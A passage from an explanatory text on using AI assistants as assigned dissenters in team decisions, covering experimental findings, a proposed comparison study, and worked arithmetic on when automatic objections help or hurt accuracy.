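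An LLM told to object after every eight messages is an assigned dissenter. Senior participants in the 96-person experiment noticed that the AI changed its position as the group's view shifted, so they took it less seriously. But an AI dissenter has one advantage over a human one, who may annoy powerful colleagues and suffer for it later.

Some of the relayed messages carried the junior's real view, but the seniors could easily dismiss it because it seemed to come from the AI. This suggests that dissent may have much less influence when listeners don't know that a colleague believes it. In the film-review experiments, however, second opinions had similar effects whether participants thought they came from a person or an AI. But those participants saw only a verdict and worked alone, with no junior colleague's view to consider or ignore.

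None of these experiments compared an AI advocate with a colleague who sincerely held the same objection. Researchers could have different groups hear the same objection, in the same words, from a member who believes it, a member told to raise it, or an AI. They could then count the new facts and alternatives each group discussed and the planted errors it corrected. Satisfaction ratings would not be enough, because a group can enjoy a discussion that changes nobody's mind.

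Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to use AI to make room for real dissent. Before the vote, the booking team's assistant could ask, "Does a 2% failure rate match what callers told you?" The member who answered the phones could then give her evidence in her own name without having to interrupt. This wouldn't protect a junior member who risks punishment for disagreeing. The relay system's designers suggest letting her edit the AI's wording, approve it and choose when it appears, but they have not yet tested these changes.

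### The challenger can be wrong too

The team has to evaluate an AI's objection like any other AI contribution. Suppose an AI advocate wrongly tells the booking team that the 2% must exclude people who gave up before paying. The team might distrust the figure for the wrong reason, or spend ten minutes on a problem that doesn't exist. *Amplifying Minority Voices* likewise warns that promoting a minority's view without validating it may introduce new bias.

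An advocate that objects every time will often be arguing against the right answer. If an AI's summaries are right in 80 of 100 cases, the advocate attacks 80 right summaries and 20 wrong ones. Let *g* be the share of wrong summaries that the team drops because of the objection, and *b* the share of right ones. The number of correct decisions rises only if

20 × *g* > 80 × *b*

The objections therefore have to be more than four times as likely to make the team drop a wrong summary as a right one. If they lead the team to drop half of the wrong summaries, they must lead it to drop fewer than one in eight of the right ones. The requirement is looser when accepting a wrong summary does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does four times as much harm, *g* only has to be larger than *b*.

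Fluent arguments alone are unlikely to meet this standard, because an LLM can write a good case against a true statement. The advocate in the hiring experiment was instructed to give strong reasons for a rival candidate whenever it challenged a consensus, and it had no information about whether the consensus was right. An objection is more useful if it points to evidence that the team can check. A team can confirm or reject "Table 4 gives a different figure for the whole trial" in seconds, but "the trial may not be representative" could be said of any trial and could start a long argument.

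As with panels of AI advisers, the summary and the objection may also share a mistake. If the same model wrote both, the advocate may criticise the launch date, the training plan and the tone of the conclusion without questioning the 2%. The team might then think it had challenged the summary thoroughly. At least one person should read the report itself and look for objections before reading the AI's.

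Groups can also ignore a good objection. The report on the 96-person experiment suggests asking each member for a short reply or a new confidence rating before the group makes its decision. Compulsory replies would take time, though, and could become a formality, like the forcing steps described earlier.

The booking team could test an advocate the same way as the shared display described earlier, using old summaries whose errors the team already knows. Suppose the advocate's objections lead colleagues to reject 10 more of the 20 wrong summaries but also 12 more of the 80 right ones. They would make two more mistakes in total, so the advocate would be worth using only if accepting a wrong summary did more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Counting the time spent on its objections would raise that threshold.
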